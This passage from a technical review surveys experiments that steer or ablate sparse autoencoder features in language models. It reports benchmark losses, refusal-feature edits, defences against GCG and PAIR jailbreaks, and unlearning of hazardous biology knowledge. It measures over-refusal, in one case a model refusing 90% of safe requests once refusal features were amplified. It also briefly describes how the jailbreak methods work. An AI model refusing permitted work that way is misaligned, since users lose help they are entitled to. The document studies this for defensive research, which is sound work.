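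Accuracy was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The team was surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features on MMLU, and for most of them on PubMedQA. Sample outputs deteriorated similarly. The team asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". At strength 0, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for gender bias awareness at 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and commented on how many nurses are women. At 12, it never finished the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

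Anthropic's post does not restate the unit of these strengths. It describes adding a constant in the feature's direction, but refers to Templeton and colleagues for details, and they clamped features to multiples of their maximum activation. If the strengths are such multiples, the model that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, at 10 times the maximum, was well outside the sweet spot but still wrote fluently. The method also determines whether strength 0 is a true baseline, because adding zero changes nothing but clamping to zero removes the feature.

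The team identified the sweet spot from the shape of the curves, since it had set no limit in advance on how large a loss was acceptable. The curves fluctuate near zero, so a loss of a point or two inside the sweet spot could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic says that reading the answer probabilities directly, instead of sampling ten answers per question, would have been more precise but would have taken a lot of engineering.

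### Side effects inside the sweet spot

Even where MMLU accuracy held up, the edits changed the models' behaviour in ways the team had not expected. The team tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions that measures reliance on stereotypes in nine categories, including age, disability and religion. Moving the feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate on text about age.

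Strengthening political features had similar side effects. The feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for the claim that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed them by only 3.9%. Both results fit the earlier evidence that labels based on the texts that activate a feature poorly predict what editing it will do.

Strengthening either of two features lowered bias in all nine categories. Setting the multiple-perspectives feature to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. Strengthening the neutrality and impartiality feature slightly lowered BBQ accuracy. These were the best results among 29 features, so part of the benefit may be luck, and testing them on new questions would be fairer.

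### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 while the model responded to 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and harmful requests, with many of the harmful ones framed as hypothetical scenarios or role play. Feature 22373 increased refusals of harmful requests the most, followed by feature 20528.

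The table shows the results on the full tests, all in percent. The refusal rates are for WildGuard.

| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
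| Both at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

At the top of the range, capability scores fell much faster than refusals rose. Raising the clamp on feature 22373 from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by 5 points but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34. With both features clamped at 12, the model refused nearly every harmful request and scored about as well on MMLU as random guessing would.

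On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 53.8%. O'Brien and colleagues presented its questions as statements to mark true or false, so guessing would score roughly 50%. The model therefore lost about three quarters of its margin over guessing, the same share as on MMLU, although the raw scores make TruthfulQA look the least affected.

The choice of feature mattered as much as how strongly it was amplified. At similar MMLU scores, amplifying feature 20528 made the model refuse fewer harmful requests than amplifying feature 22373, but the model also wrongly refused only half as many safe ones, and its GSM8K score fell less. O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 for their main experiments because it strongly affected refusals, so the main losses they report may be larger than those from a more cautious choice.

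The model with an unedited SAE reconstruction in place scored 66.5% on MMLU, 2.3 points below the original model, and 85.7% on GSM8K, 3.2 points above it. The main experiments restored the reconstruction error, so the losses in the table do not include this MMLU loss.

### Which answers went wrong

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether strengthening the refusal feature made the model refuse benchmark questions. They found no refusals in any of the three benchmarks; the model was answering the questions but getting them wrong.

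Accuracy fell in every one of the 57 MMLU subjects. High school world history fell the most, from 81.4% to 27.0%, and college mathematics the least, from 35% to 30%. But the model had only 10 points to lose in college mathematics, so the picture changes if each loss is a share of the margin above guessing:

| Subject | Before | After | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school world history | 81.4% | 27.0% | 96% |
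| Professional medicine | 73.5% | 26.1% | 98% |
| Professional law | 49.2% | 26.0% | 96% |
| College mathematics | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50% |
| World religions | 74.3% | 52.1% | 45% |
| Anatomy | 63.0% | 50.4% | 33% |

Law lost less than half as many points as world history, but accuracy in both ended near the 25% expected from guessing. The model kept the most accuracy in subjects that consist largely of short factual questions, such as anatomy and world religions. History, medicine and law questions often include a long passage or case, so an edit at every token disturbs more text. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, since accuracy in econometrics and accounting also fell almost to 25%.

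The strengthened model also chose C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the letters. For this bias alone to lower MMLU to 36%, the model would have had to replace about three quarters of its answers with C. The bias can't explain the losses on GSM8K, where answers are numbers. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model answered that 270 units were empty, but the correct answer is 30.

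### A philosophy feature and a second model

To check whether the damage was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature in Phi-3 Mini that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Benchmark scores fell about as much as they had with the refusal feature, and in some cases more. The model credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing" and answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription with remarks on Kant, but it still correctly located the United Nations headquarters.

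O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering, not a trade-off between safety and ability. The philosophy result is evidence against a trade-off specific to safety, but weaker evidence for a claim about features in general, because the philosophy feature came from the same refusal about Molotov cocktails rather than a random sample.

They then repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a new SAE on its sixth layer. Of the two refusal features they found, feature 28305 did less harm to benchmark scores for a similar gain in refusals:

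| Clamp | Harmful requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

MMLU scores decline gradually as the clamp increases, while GSM8K scores stay fairly steady until a clamp of 2 and drop sharply by 3. At a clamp of 3, MMLU has fallen by 15 points, but the model can hardly solve a word problem, which MMLU alone would not show. One would expect this pattern if small errors build up over a written solution.

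Clamping the other refusal feature to 6 lowered the MMLU score to 3.7%. This is far below what random guessing would score, so most of the replies presumably contained no readable answer. A score this low shows that the model had become unusable, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the model had lost.

GSM8K rose by 5 points at a clamp of 1, and in Phi-3 Mini it rose with the unedited reconstruction too. It is unlikely that such different changes all improved arithmetic. The prompt told the model to make the last number in its reply the answer, so a slight disturbance may have helped by changing how the replies ended. (Anyone consulting the paper should also know that its summary of the Llama results has an apparent copying error. It says the model refused 60.65% of the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in a test called XSTest, which is the GSM8K score from the same row. The full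 results say 8%.)

### How much strength the task needs

At low strengths, the same edits offered a much better bargain against one kind of attack. GCG is an automated method that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request so that the model begins by agreeing to it. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 22373 and 20528 in Phi-3 Mini together at low values:

| Clamp on both features | Successful GCG attacks | MMLU | GSM8K |
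|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 64.2% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 61.7% | 81.7% |

Clamping at 4 stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and lowered the MMLU score by 3 points. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GCG works by suppressing refusal features, in which case keeping them slightly active is enough to block it.

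PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds, was much harder to stop. Clamping feature 22373 to 6 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 82%. Reducing it to 10% required a clamp of 12, at which MMLU was 36%. A developer could therefore use this edit against GCG with little loss of capability, but not against PAIR. Whether a tolerable strength exists depends on both the strength needed for the intended effect and the strength at which damage starts.

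### Multiplying the feature instead of clamping it

O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the refusal feature's activation, which should have no effect on text where the feature is inactive. Multiplying by 100 barely changed the benchmark scores, with MMLU at 67.7%. A factor of 250 lowered MMLU to 43.7%, and factors of 500 and 1,000 lowered it to 1.8% and 0.3%.

The collapse shows that the feature was active on ordinary exam questions, though its activation must have been small. Multiplying it by 250 hurt MMLU scores about as much as clamping it to a value between 10 and 12, which suggests a typical activation of 0.04 or 0.05. This estimate is rough because the activation surely varied from token to token.

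A feature with a small value may not have been active. O'Brien and colleagues describe multiplying the pre-activation, the number the encoder computes for a feature before the SAE selects which features to keep. If they multiplied it before that selection, the feature could have entered the 32 that their TopK SAE keeps at each token. Either way, scaling by large factors is much less selective than it looks.

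Their last variant used a separate classifier and clamped the feature to 12 only on prompts that the classifier judged unsafe. The model then refused 85.9% of harmful WildGuard requests and 9.1% of safe ones, and it scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. The loss of 2.6 points on MMLU is unexpected, because the model was supposed to bypass the SAE on prompts judged safe. All three benchmark scores are within about a point of those for the unedited reconstruction. This suggests that the SAE may have stayed in place by mistake, though the classifier might instead have flagged about 8% of the exam questions as unsafe.

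### Supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3

If a feature represents reasoning, strengthening it might make a model reason better. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using Gemma 3 12B and an SAE from *Gemma Scope 2*. They chose the three features at layer 22 whose activations differed most between mathematics problems with worked solutions and general web text. They added each feature's decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum activation, then tested the model on GPQA and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

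| Feature strengthened | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| 1053 | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 578 | 33.3% | 26.7% |

None of the features improved reasoning, and one edit lowered the GPQA score by 24 points. The abstract describes these results as "minimal changes", which is fair for the lack of improvement but a poor description of the 24-point drop.

The GPQA percentages are consistent with a set of 198 questions, and the AIME percentages with a set of 30. If so, the model answered 27 GPQA questions correctly with feature 1053 strengthened, while guessing among four options would give about 50. A score that low is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have often failed to produce a readable letter, or kept choosing one that was usually wrong. Strengthening feature 578 lowered the GPQA score by nine questions, which could be due to chance. The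 drop from eight correct AIME answers to six with feature 1053 could also be due to chance.

Other tests by Ma and colleagues make it doubtful that these features represent reasoning. For each combination of model and dataset, they took the top 100 candidates and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without any reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became noticeably more active. Many of the rest responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down". Strengthening such a feature might make a model write in the style of a worked solution without helping it solve the problem.

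### Milder edits in newer experiments

Some 2026 experiments found much smaller losses. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to shift models' answers to questionnaires about moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. For each value, they combined the decoder directions of ten SAE features into one vector. Because the length of the residual stream differs between models by orders of magnitude, they expressed the vector's strength as a fraction of the typical length at that layer, measured on 10,000 web documents.

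Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost about 3.4 points on a sample of 2,000 MMLU questions at a fraction of 0.20 in either direction, and 1.6 points at 0.10 in the positive direction. The other three models tested with SAE features, two Qwen models and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, lost 1.3 points or less at 0.20. Yu and colleagues describe this whole range as preserving capability, though the 3.4-point loss is noticeable.

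These edits changed only the last token of the prompt, and the scoring compared the probabilities of the four letters at that token. The edits therefore didn't affect how the model read the question, and it wrote nothing afterwards. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. When the experimenters extended the edits from the last prompt token to all tokens, the comparison methods at their best settings collapsed on MMLU, and the model wrote fragments of web addresses instead of answers. The paper's own method had only small side effects even then.

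The choice of benchmark can also hide a loss of capability. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, looked for features whose activation on a harmful request changes when someone wraps the request in a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's safety training. They shifted those features back by a multiple of the average change, which raises some and lowers others. Good protection often required shifting tens to hundreds of features. In four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged even when safety improved greatly, but scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, fell roughly linearly as safety improved.

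Assogba and colleagues also set limits in advance on how far MMLU, IFEval or fluency could fall, starting at 5 points, and reported the safest setting within each limit. This is more informative than reporting a single best setting, because readers can choose the limit that suits their purpose.

Strengthening a feature can raise scores on tasks the feature is relevant to. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) describes strengthening features for the language of the test question, at one shared strength of 0.6. Average accuracy in a Gemma model rose by 4.75 points on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, by 1.61 on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and by 5.13 on PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, though not every language improved. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a strength chosen separately for each language, XCOPA accuracy rose from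 58.8% to 62.2%. These results cover only the intended tasks, so they do not show whether either model became worse at anything else.

The decline at high strengths also occurs with steering vectors that don't come from SAEs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a study of steering vectors in general, found that MMLU accuracy fell as the strength of a vector for "evil" increased.

### Why the safe range differs

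Much of the disagreement between these results comes from the different units used for strength. Claude 3 Sonnet kept its MMLU score up to a strength of 5, while Gemma 3 12B lost most of its GPQA score at 2, Phi-3 Mini lost 10 points of MMLU at 10, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points at 2.5. The strengths for Claude are probably multiples of a feature's maximum activation on the SAE's training data, and those for Gemma are multiples of a maximum on mathematical text. The strengths for Phi-3 Mini and Llama are raw activation values from two different SAEs, and O'Brien and colleagues do not relate them to the features' normal maxima.

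Dividing the steering strength by the length of the activation removes this problem, but it does not give a single limit that works for every model. Anthropic kept the ratio to about 0.1 in Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's researchers first screened features in GPT-4o at 0.4. Yu and colleagues found that the same ratio lowered one model's score by over 3 points and barely changed another's.

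The edits also differed in which layer and which tokens they changed. O'Brien and colleagues edited the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers, so 26 later layers processed the change, whereas Anthropic's SAE was in the middle of its model. Anthropic edited the question as well as the answer, and suspects that this affected how the model interpreted the question. Yu and colleagues avoided this by editing one token.

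Two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini produced MMLU scores 21.5 points apart, even with the same model, SAE, layer and clamp. This makes it harder to generalise Anthropic's finding of a sweet spot in steering strength shared across features. If Anthropic measured strength in multiples of each feature's own maximum, that scaling may have evened out some differences between features. Alternatively, Anthropic may have missed these differences because it tested only nine strengths, some of them far apart.

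A safe range therefore applies only to the model, SAE, feature, edited tokens and benchmarks used to measure it. For a new edit, measuring the range again is safer than reusing an earlier one. The measurement should include GSM8K, which gave the clearest sign that Llama was about to fail.

### Which controls were missing

None of these experiments reported benchmark scores for a matched random control, so their results don't show how much of the damage was specific to the refusal, philosophy or reasoning-style features.

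The Asian food feature on Anthropic's list can serve as a rough control because it has little to do with social bias. MMLU scores held up over the same steering range for this feature as for the others. This suggests that the size of the change to the model's activations affects MMLU scores more than the feature's meaning does, though confirming this would require comparing changes of equal size.

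Ma and colleagues tested three features at a single strength, so their results can't show at what strength the damage began. Testing a few random features at the same strength would have shown whether a loss of 24 points on GPQA was unusual. Counting unreadable answers separately would have helped explain the scores that were worse than guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to having the control they needed. To find features that affect refusal in Phi-3 Mini, they had already clamped each of 52 features to a value of 12, and most of these left the refusal rate within ten points of where it started. They reported benchmark results for only three of the 52. Running MMLU on the other 49 would have shown whether the 33-point loss was exceptional or typical of clamping a feature in that layer to 12.

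## Experiments that remove features

To test whether an edit removes knowledge, researchers suppress features that activate on texts about a subject, then check whether the model gets worse at questions about that subject but not at MMLU. They usually use the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Several edits have cut WMDP scores nearly to chance while lowering MMLU scores by a few points or less. Newer experiments cast doubt on whether these edits removed the knowledge.

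### How the standard test works

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues developed a method that later experiments followed, using the assistant versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. To choose features, they counted how often each one fired on texts related to bioweapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that fired on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they fired on the hazardous texts, and suppressed the top 10, 20 or 50.

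The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions. To exclude lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues counted only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. This left 522 questions for Gemma 2 2B and 172 for Gemma 2B. They applied the same check to MMLU questions on US history, geography, computer science and human aging, which left 300 for Gemma 2 2B and 97 for Gemma 2B. They also measured the rise in next-token loss on 50,000 tokens of web text.

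A question that passes the check may still not test knowledge. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. When the prompt showed only the options and not the question, Gemma 2B still chose the correct answer in every order for 39 of its 172 questions. An edit could lower the score on such questions just by changing how the model guesses from the options, without removing any knowledge.

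### Why negative values worked and zero did not

Farrell and colleagues concluded that setting features to zero is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. Their most detailed evidence is a question about bats, which Gemma 2B still answered correctly with an evolution feature set to zero but got wrong at about −20. The right answer began to lose probability at around −10, and MMLU accuracy did not drop until they clamped the feature below −30. When they reordered the answer options, the edited model was wrong in 19 of the 24 orders, close to the 18 expected from guessing. For other features and questions, the number of orders it got wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

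Clamping a feature to a negative value can change a model's answer when setting it to zero does not. Suppose six features, each with an activation of 5, each add one unit to the score of the right answer, giving it a lead of six units. Zeroing one feature reduces the lead to five. Clamping that feature to −30 instead changes its contribution from +1 to −6. This puts the right answer one unit behind, so the model answers wrongly even though the other five features still add to the right answer's score.

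Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs. Steering a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when many features represent the concept, but zeroing features removes the concept only if the experimenter has found all the features that represent it. Some of their tests therefore zero a small group of features to check how completely the group captures a concept.

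A negative clamp also sets the feature to a value that ordinary SAEs never produce. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes an SAE design that allows negative activations, in which one feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Negative values in an ordinary SAE do not acquire such a meaning during training, so a strong negative clamp does not simply return the model to a state without the concept.

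Zeroing a feature can sometimes have a strong effect. In *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, a course project report, ablating one Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B greatly lowered the model's scores on prompts about Harry Potter. A feature so close to the output can directly raise the probability of particular words, and zeroing it removes that effect. Farrell and colleagues edited earlier layers, and the layers after them can still compensate for a missing feature.

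### Side effects compared with fine-tuning

Farrell and colleagues compared their edits with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes weights at three layers. RMU changes the direction and size of the model's activations on hazardous texts and keeps its activations on Wikipedia text close to the original.

In Gemma 2 2B, SAE edits and RMU could lower the WMDP score by similar amounts, but the SAE edits caused more errors on MMLU. On web text, however, the SAE edits raised the loss less than RMU did. The paper's summary, that SAE edits have similar or larger side effects, therefore fits the MMLU results but not the loss.

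One possible reason for the difference is that some of the suppressed features help the model answer multiple-choice questions in general. Farrell and colleagues checked for this in a second selection method, which dropped any feature whose suppression caused more than a few errors on 300 unrelated MMLU questions. They also found that for 3–5% of the candidates, suppression raised the loss enormously without removing any more knowledge. RMU had a different side effect, raising the share of questions that Gemma 2B answered with A from 25% to 62%.

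They then tested whether the chosen features' directions mattered. In this kind of edit, the encoder detects the topic and the decoder direction changes the activation. They kept the same triggers but pushed along the decoder directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss more. In Gemma 2B, the random directions worked about as well as the chosen ones, so at least in that model, the edit may have worked by detecting biology and disrupting the model whenever the topic appeared.

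### What the 0.99 in SAEBench means

Karvonen and colleagues turn this procedure into a score for comparing SAEs. They select 10 or 20 features that fire on at most 0.1% or 1% of Wikipedia tokens, and clamp them to −25, −50, −100 or −200 wherever they fire. They keep those of the 16 settings with an MMLU accuracy above 0.99 and report the lowest WMDP accuracy among them.

No small model answers 99% of MMLU correctly. The 0.99 refers only to questions in the same four subjects that pass the check on all 24 orders:

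retained accuracy = correct answers after the edit / questions the unedited model gets right in every order

The unedited model scores 1 by definition. With 300 qualifying questions, the number Farrell and colleagues had, a setting that produces more than two errors is rejected.

This strict limit covers only 300 of the 725 test questions in the four subjects, about 41%, and they are the ones the model answers most reliably. An edit would probably first change answers that the model gets right only in some orders, which the limit doesn't cover. If an edit leaves all 300 answers intact but lowers accuracy on the other 425 questions from 45% to 35%, the retained accuracy is still 1, but ordinary accuracy in the four subjects falls by 5.9 points.

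The rule prevents a weak edit from scoring well merely by preserving MMLU accuracy, because it ranks the permitted settings by how far they lower WMDP accuracy. However, it chooses and scores the best setting on the same questions, which slightly inflates the result.

Scores on this test depend heavily on the layer. SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B scored near zero whatever their size, so no permitted setting removed much knowledge. By those layers, the model has probably moved the information needed to answer from the words of the question to the final token, so suppressing features on those words has little effect. Karvonen and colleagues describe this effect in a spelling task. They also used only the biology questions, because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on most other unlearning tests for a lower score to show that knowledge had been removed.

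### Editing only when the topic comes up

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts at any token where a selected feature fires, so one stray activation in a history question triggers it. Later researchers tried to make the trigger more selective.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested two such methods on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. One is the Refusal Clamp described earlier. The other, Clamp Prime, sets five features to −300 when they exceed a small threshold. They counted every question, whether or not the unedited model reliably knew the answer:

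| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both clamps brought WMDP closer to the 25% expected from guessing than RMU did. They also cost the model 14 and 26 correct answers out of 725 on MMLU, while RMU cost it none. Khoriaty and colleagues nevertheless list fewer side effects than RMU among their contributions. Their case rests on a combined score that they call alignment:

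alignment = R(MMLU) × (1 − R(WMDP))

R is the share of the model's margin above guessing that remains after the edit, capped at 1. Refusal Clamp kept 88% of the margin on MMLU and 6.5% on WMDP, which gives a score of 0.823. RMU kept all of it on MMLU and 19% on WMDP, which gives 0.807. Refusal Clamp therefore scores higher, even though it removed an eighth of the model's measured ability in the four MMLU subjects. Anyone who needs the model for ordinary work would probably choose RMU.

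The four subjects may also miss most of the harm. The features that trigger Refusal Clamp have labels such as the coronavirus pandemic, respiratory illness, mental health and safety rules for public spaces. Questions about medicine or public health would often activate these features, but only one of the four subjects, human aging, is close to those topics.

Refusal Clamp probably does not work by making the model refuse. It sets the feature to a large negative value, which should make refusals rarer if the feature's label is right. In a small test, Khoriaty and colleagues added optimised text to a WMDP question to try to force out the answer. Both the Refusal Clamp and RMU models produced gibberish, which again looks like disruption triggered by the topic.

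Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use the whole input to decide whether to clamp features. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires. If the share is above a threshold, the method clamps all the selected features at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. For example, if the threshold is 10% and a selected feature fires on 3 of the 200 tokens in a history question, the method changes nothing, whereas the earlier method would have edited those three tokens. Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of Wikipedia passages exceed it.

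They tested the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B on questions that pass the check on all 24 orders, so the unedited model scores 100% on both tests. For each method they chose the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99% on MMLU:

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
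| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The MMLU scores differ by only about one question in 305, so the methods differ mainly on WMDP, where the guardrails clearly did better. The earlier clamp apparently had to stay weak because of stray activations. However, the result is weak evidence of how the guardrails affect harmless questions close to the hazardous topic. When Muhamed and colleagues repeated the experiment with the cybersecurity part of WMDP, they replaced computer science with biology in the MMLU set, which removed the subject most likely to show a loss of capability on such questions.

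The most recent of these methods uses SAE features to detect the unwanted subject, without editing them. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier on how often each SAE feature has fired, its highest activation so far, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens. When the classifier detects the subject, the system answers "I don't know". Otherwise the original model continues unchanged. In tests on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell substantially, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

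With this design, if the classifier wrongly fires on 2% of ordinary requests, at most 2% of ordinary answers can get worse. If it misses 3% of hazardous requests, the model answers those as well as it did before. Li and colleagues describe their approach as access control, which is accurate because all the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who runs it without the classifier can use that knowledge.

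### Changing the weights instead

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) wanted an edit that users of an open model could not simply switch off. They first found features that fired more often and more strongly on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. They then fine-tuned the model to make those features less active on the hazardous texts while keeping its activations on the harmless texts close to the original model's. The fine-tuned model runs without an SAE.

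Their tests cover more kinds of damage than the others. They used all of MMLU, a separate score for high school and college biology, and a rating from 0 to 2 for how fluently the model writes about the field. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
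| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed more of the target knowledge than RMU and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It still lowered fluency by 38%, although the MMLU score fell by less than a point. The damage was largest in writing about topics close to the target, which MMLU does not test.

RMU's measured performance also depends on who runs it. In Gemma 2 2B, Khoriaty and colleagues found no MMLU loss from RMU, while Ashuach and colleagues measured a fall from 46.3% to 42.8%. The two teams used different settings and different MMLU questions. CRISP left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 46.3% and lowered its WMDP score from 55.3% to 29.7%. But because RMU's results vary this much, outperforming it in one paper is weak evidence that SAE methods are better in general.

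### Features that several subjects share

Suppressing a feature completely also removes whatever it contributes to other subjects. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how often features are shared in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 80 most active features for each of four parts of speech and found that about 18% were common to all four, compared with about 38% for the model's own neurons.

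Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, uses the size of a feature's activation to estimate which concept it currently represents. It multiplies the activation by

1 − P(target concept | activation)

and makes no change if the activation is far outside the feature's usual range for the target. Suppose the task is to remove the category "sports" from a model that sorts news into four categories. If an activation of 60 is equally common in all four, the probability of sports is 25% and the method keeps 75% of the activation. If only sports articles produce an activation of 110, the method removes nearly all of it.

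Fereidouni and colleagues scored each edit by how much more it harmed the target concept than other concepts. With their method, which suppresses activations partially, editing SAE features worked better than editing neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With complete suppression, it worked better in only 19 of 40, no better than chance. Their method also raised perplexity less than any other they tried. The tests covered categories such as news topics and emotions but not WMDP or MMLU, so it is unknown whether partial suppression would remove hazardous knowledge. Farrell and colleagues would expect it to be too weak, because it never makes an activation negative.

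Shared features are a bigger problem when the target is narrow. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) tried to make models forget particular fictional authors while remembering others. Using features from standard SAEs damaged knowledge of the other authors almost as much as knowledge of the targets. One likely reason is that SAE training rewards features for explaining large variations in the activations, and facts about one author cause so little variation that training has little pressure to give that author a separate feature. In a Qwen model, the three main directions of variation in ordinary text had 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the target texts after removing that background.

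### The French feature

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a 2026 experiment that tested a model's ability to write a language separately from its ability to understand it, a distinction most unlearning tests do not make. The experimenters ablated a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3, then tested whether the model could write, understand and translate French. The edit suppressed the model's writing of French but preserved its comprehension of French and its performance on MMLU.

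A person who saw only the model's output might have thought it had lost its knowledge of French. The experimenters conclude that the model's ability to understand French and its tendency to write it depend on separate mechanisms. In their view, edits to SAE features are shallow because they change a model's output without changing its underlying knowledge. They suggest that other edits to activations or neurons, and possibly fine-tuning, may be shallow in the same way.

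*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier study, seems to disagree. It reports that ablating the two features most specific to a language raised next-token loss far more on text in that language than on other text. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French features together affected French more than their separate effects would suggest, but had no such extra effect on other languages. The study concludes that such ablations can take away ability in only one language.

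The two results are compatible, because loss on French text depends on how likely the model is to produce French. Suppose an edit moves 90% of the probability from French words to English ones but leaves the relative probabilities of the French words unchanged. Each correct French word is then a tenth as likely, so the loss rises by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. That would look like severe damage to the model's French, even though the model would still be as good at choosing among French words.

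Several things could explain why the model still understands French after the edit. The feature may mainly affect output, like the output features Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe. Other features, or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may carry the information needed for reading. The model may also convert French into a representation shared by many languages before the edited layer. In each case, the edit would leave the model's knowledge of French intact, which supports the shallow interpretation for this feature.

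The comprehension tests are more important evidence than the intact MMLU score, because MMLU is in English and a French feature should rarely be active there to ablate. A French translation of MMLU would be a good additional test, because the model would have to read French but could answer with a single letter.

The same interpretation is harder to justify for hazardous knowledge. A model can express one fact in many languages, so it makes sense for the choice of language to be separate from the fact, but there may be no similar switch for whether to reveal a fact about virology. The edits also differ, because the unlearning studies mostly push features far below zero, which can disrupt how the model processes a question as well as what it writes. WMDP tests whether the model can recognise the right answer among four, which is closer to comprehension than to writing, so a score near 25%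 means that the edit interfered with more than the wording of answers.

Stopping a model from giving an answer does not show that the knowledge behind it is gone. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their edits leave the knowledge in the weights, and suggest using them where people can reach a model only through a company's servers. There, an edit that reliably prevents harmful answers could be enough. For the Qwen model that drifted into Chinese, an edit that leaves the knowledge in place is even preferable, since its developers wanted it to stop writing Chinese in English answers but had no reason to make it forget the language. The French result is mainly evidence against stronger claims, such as that an edited model's weights would be safe to release.

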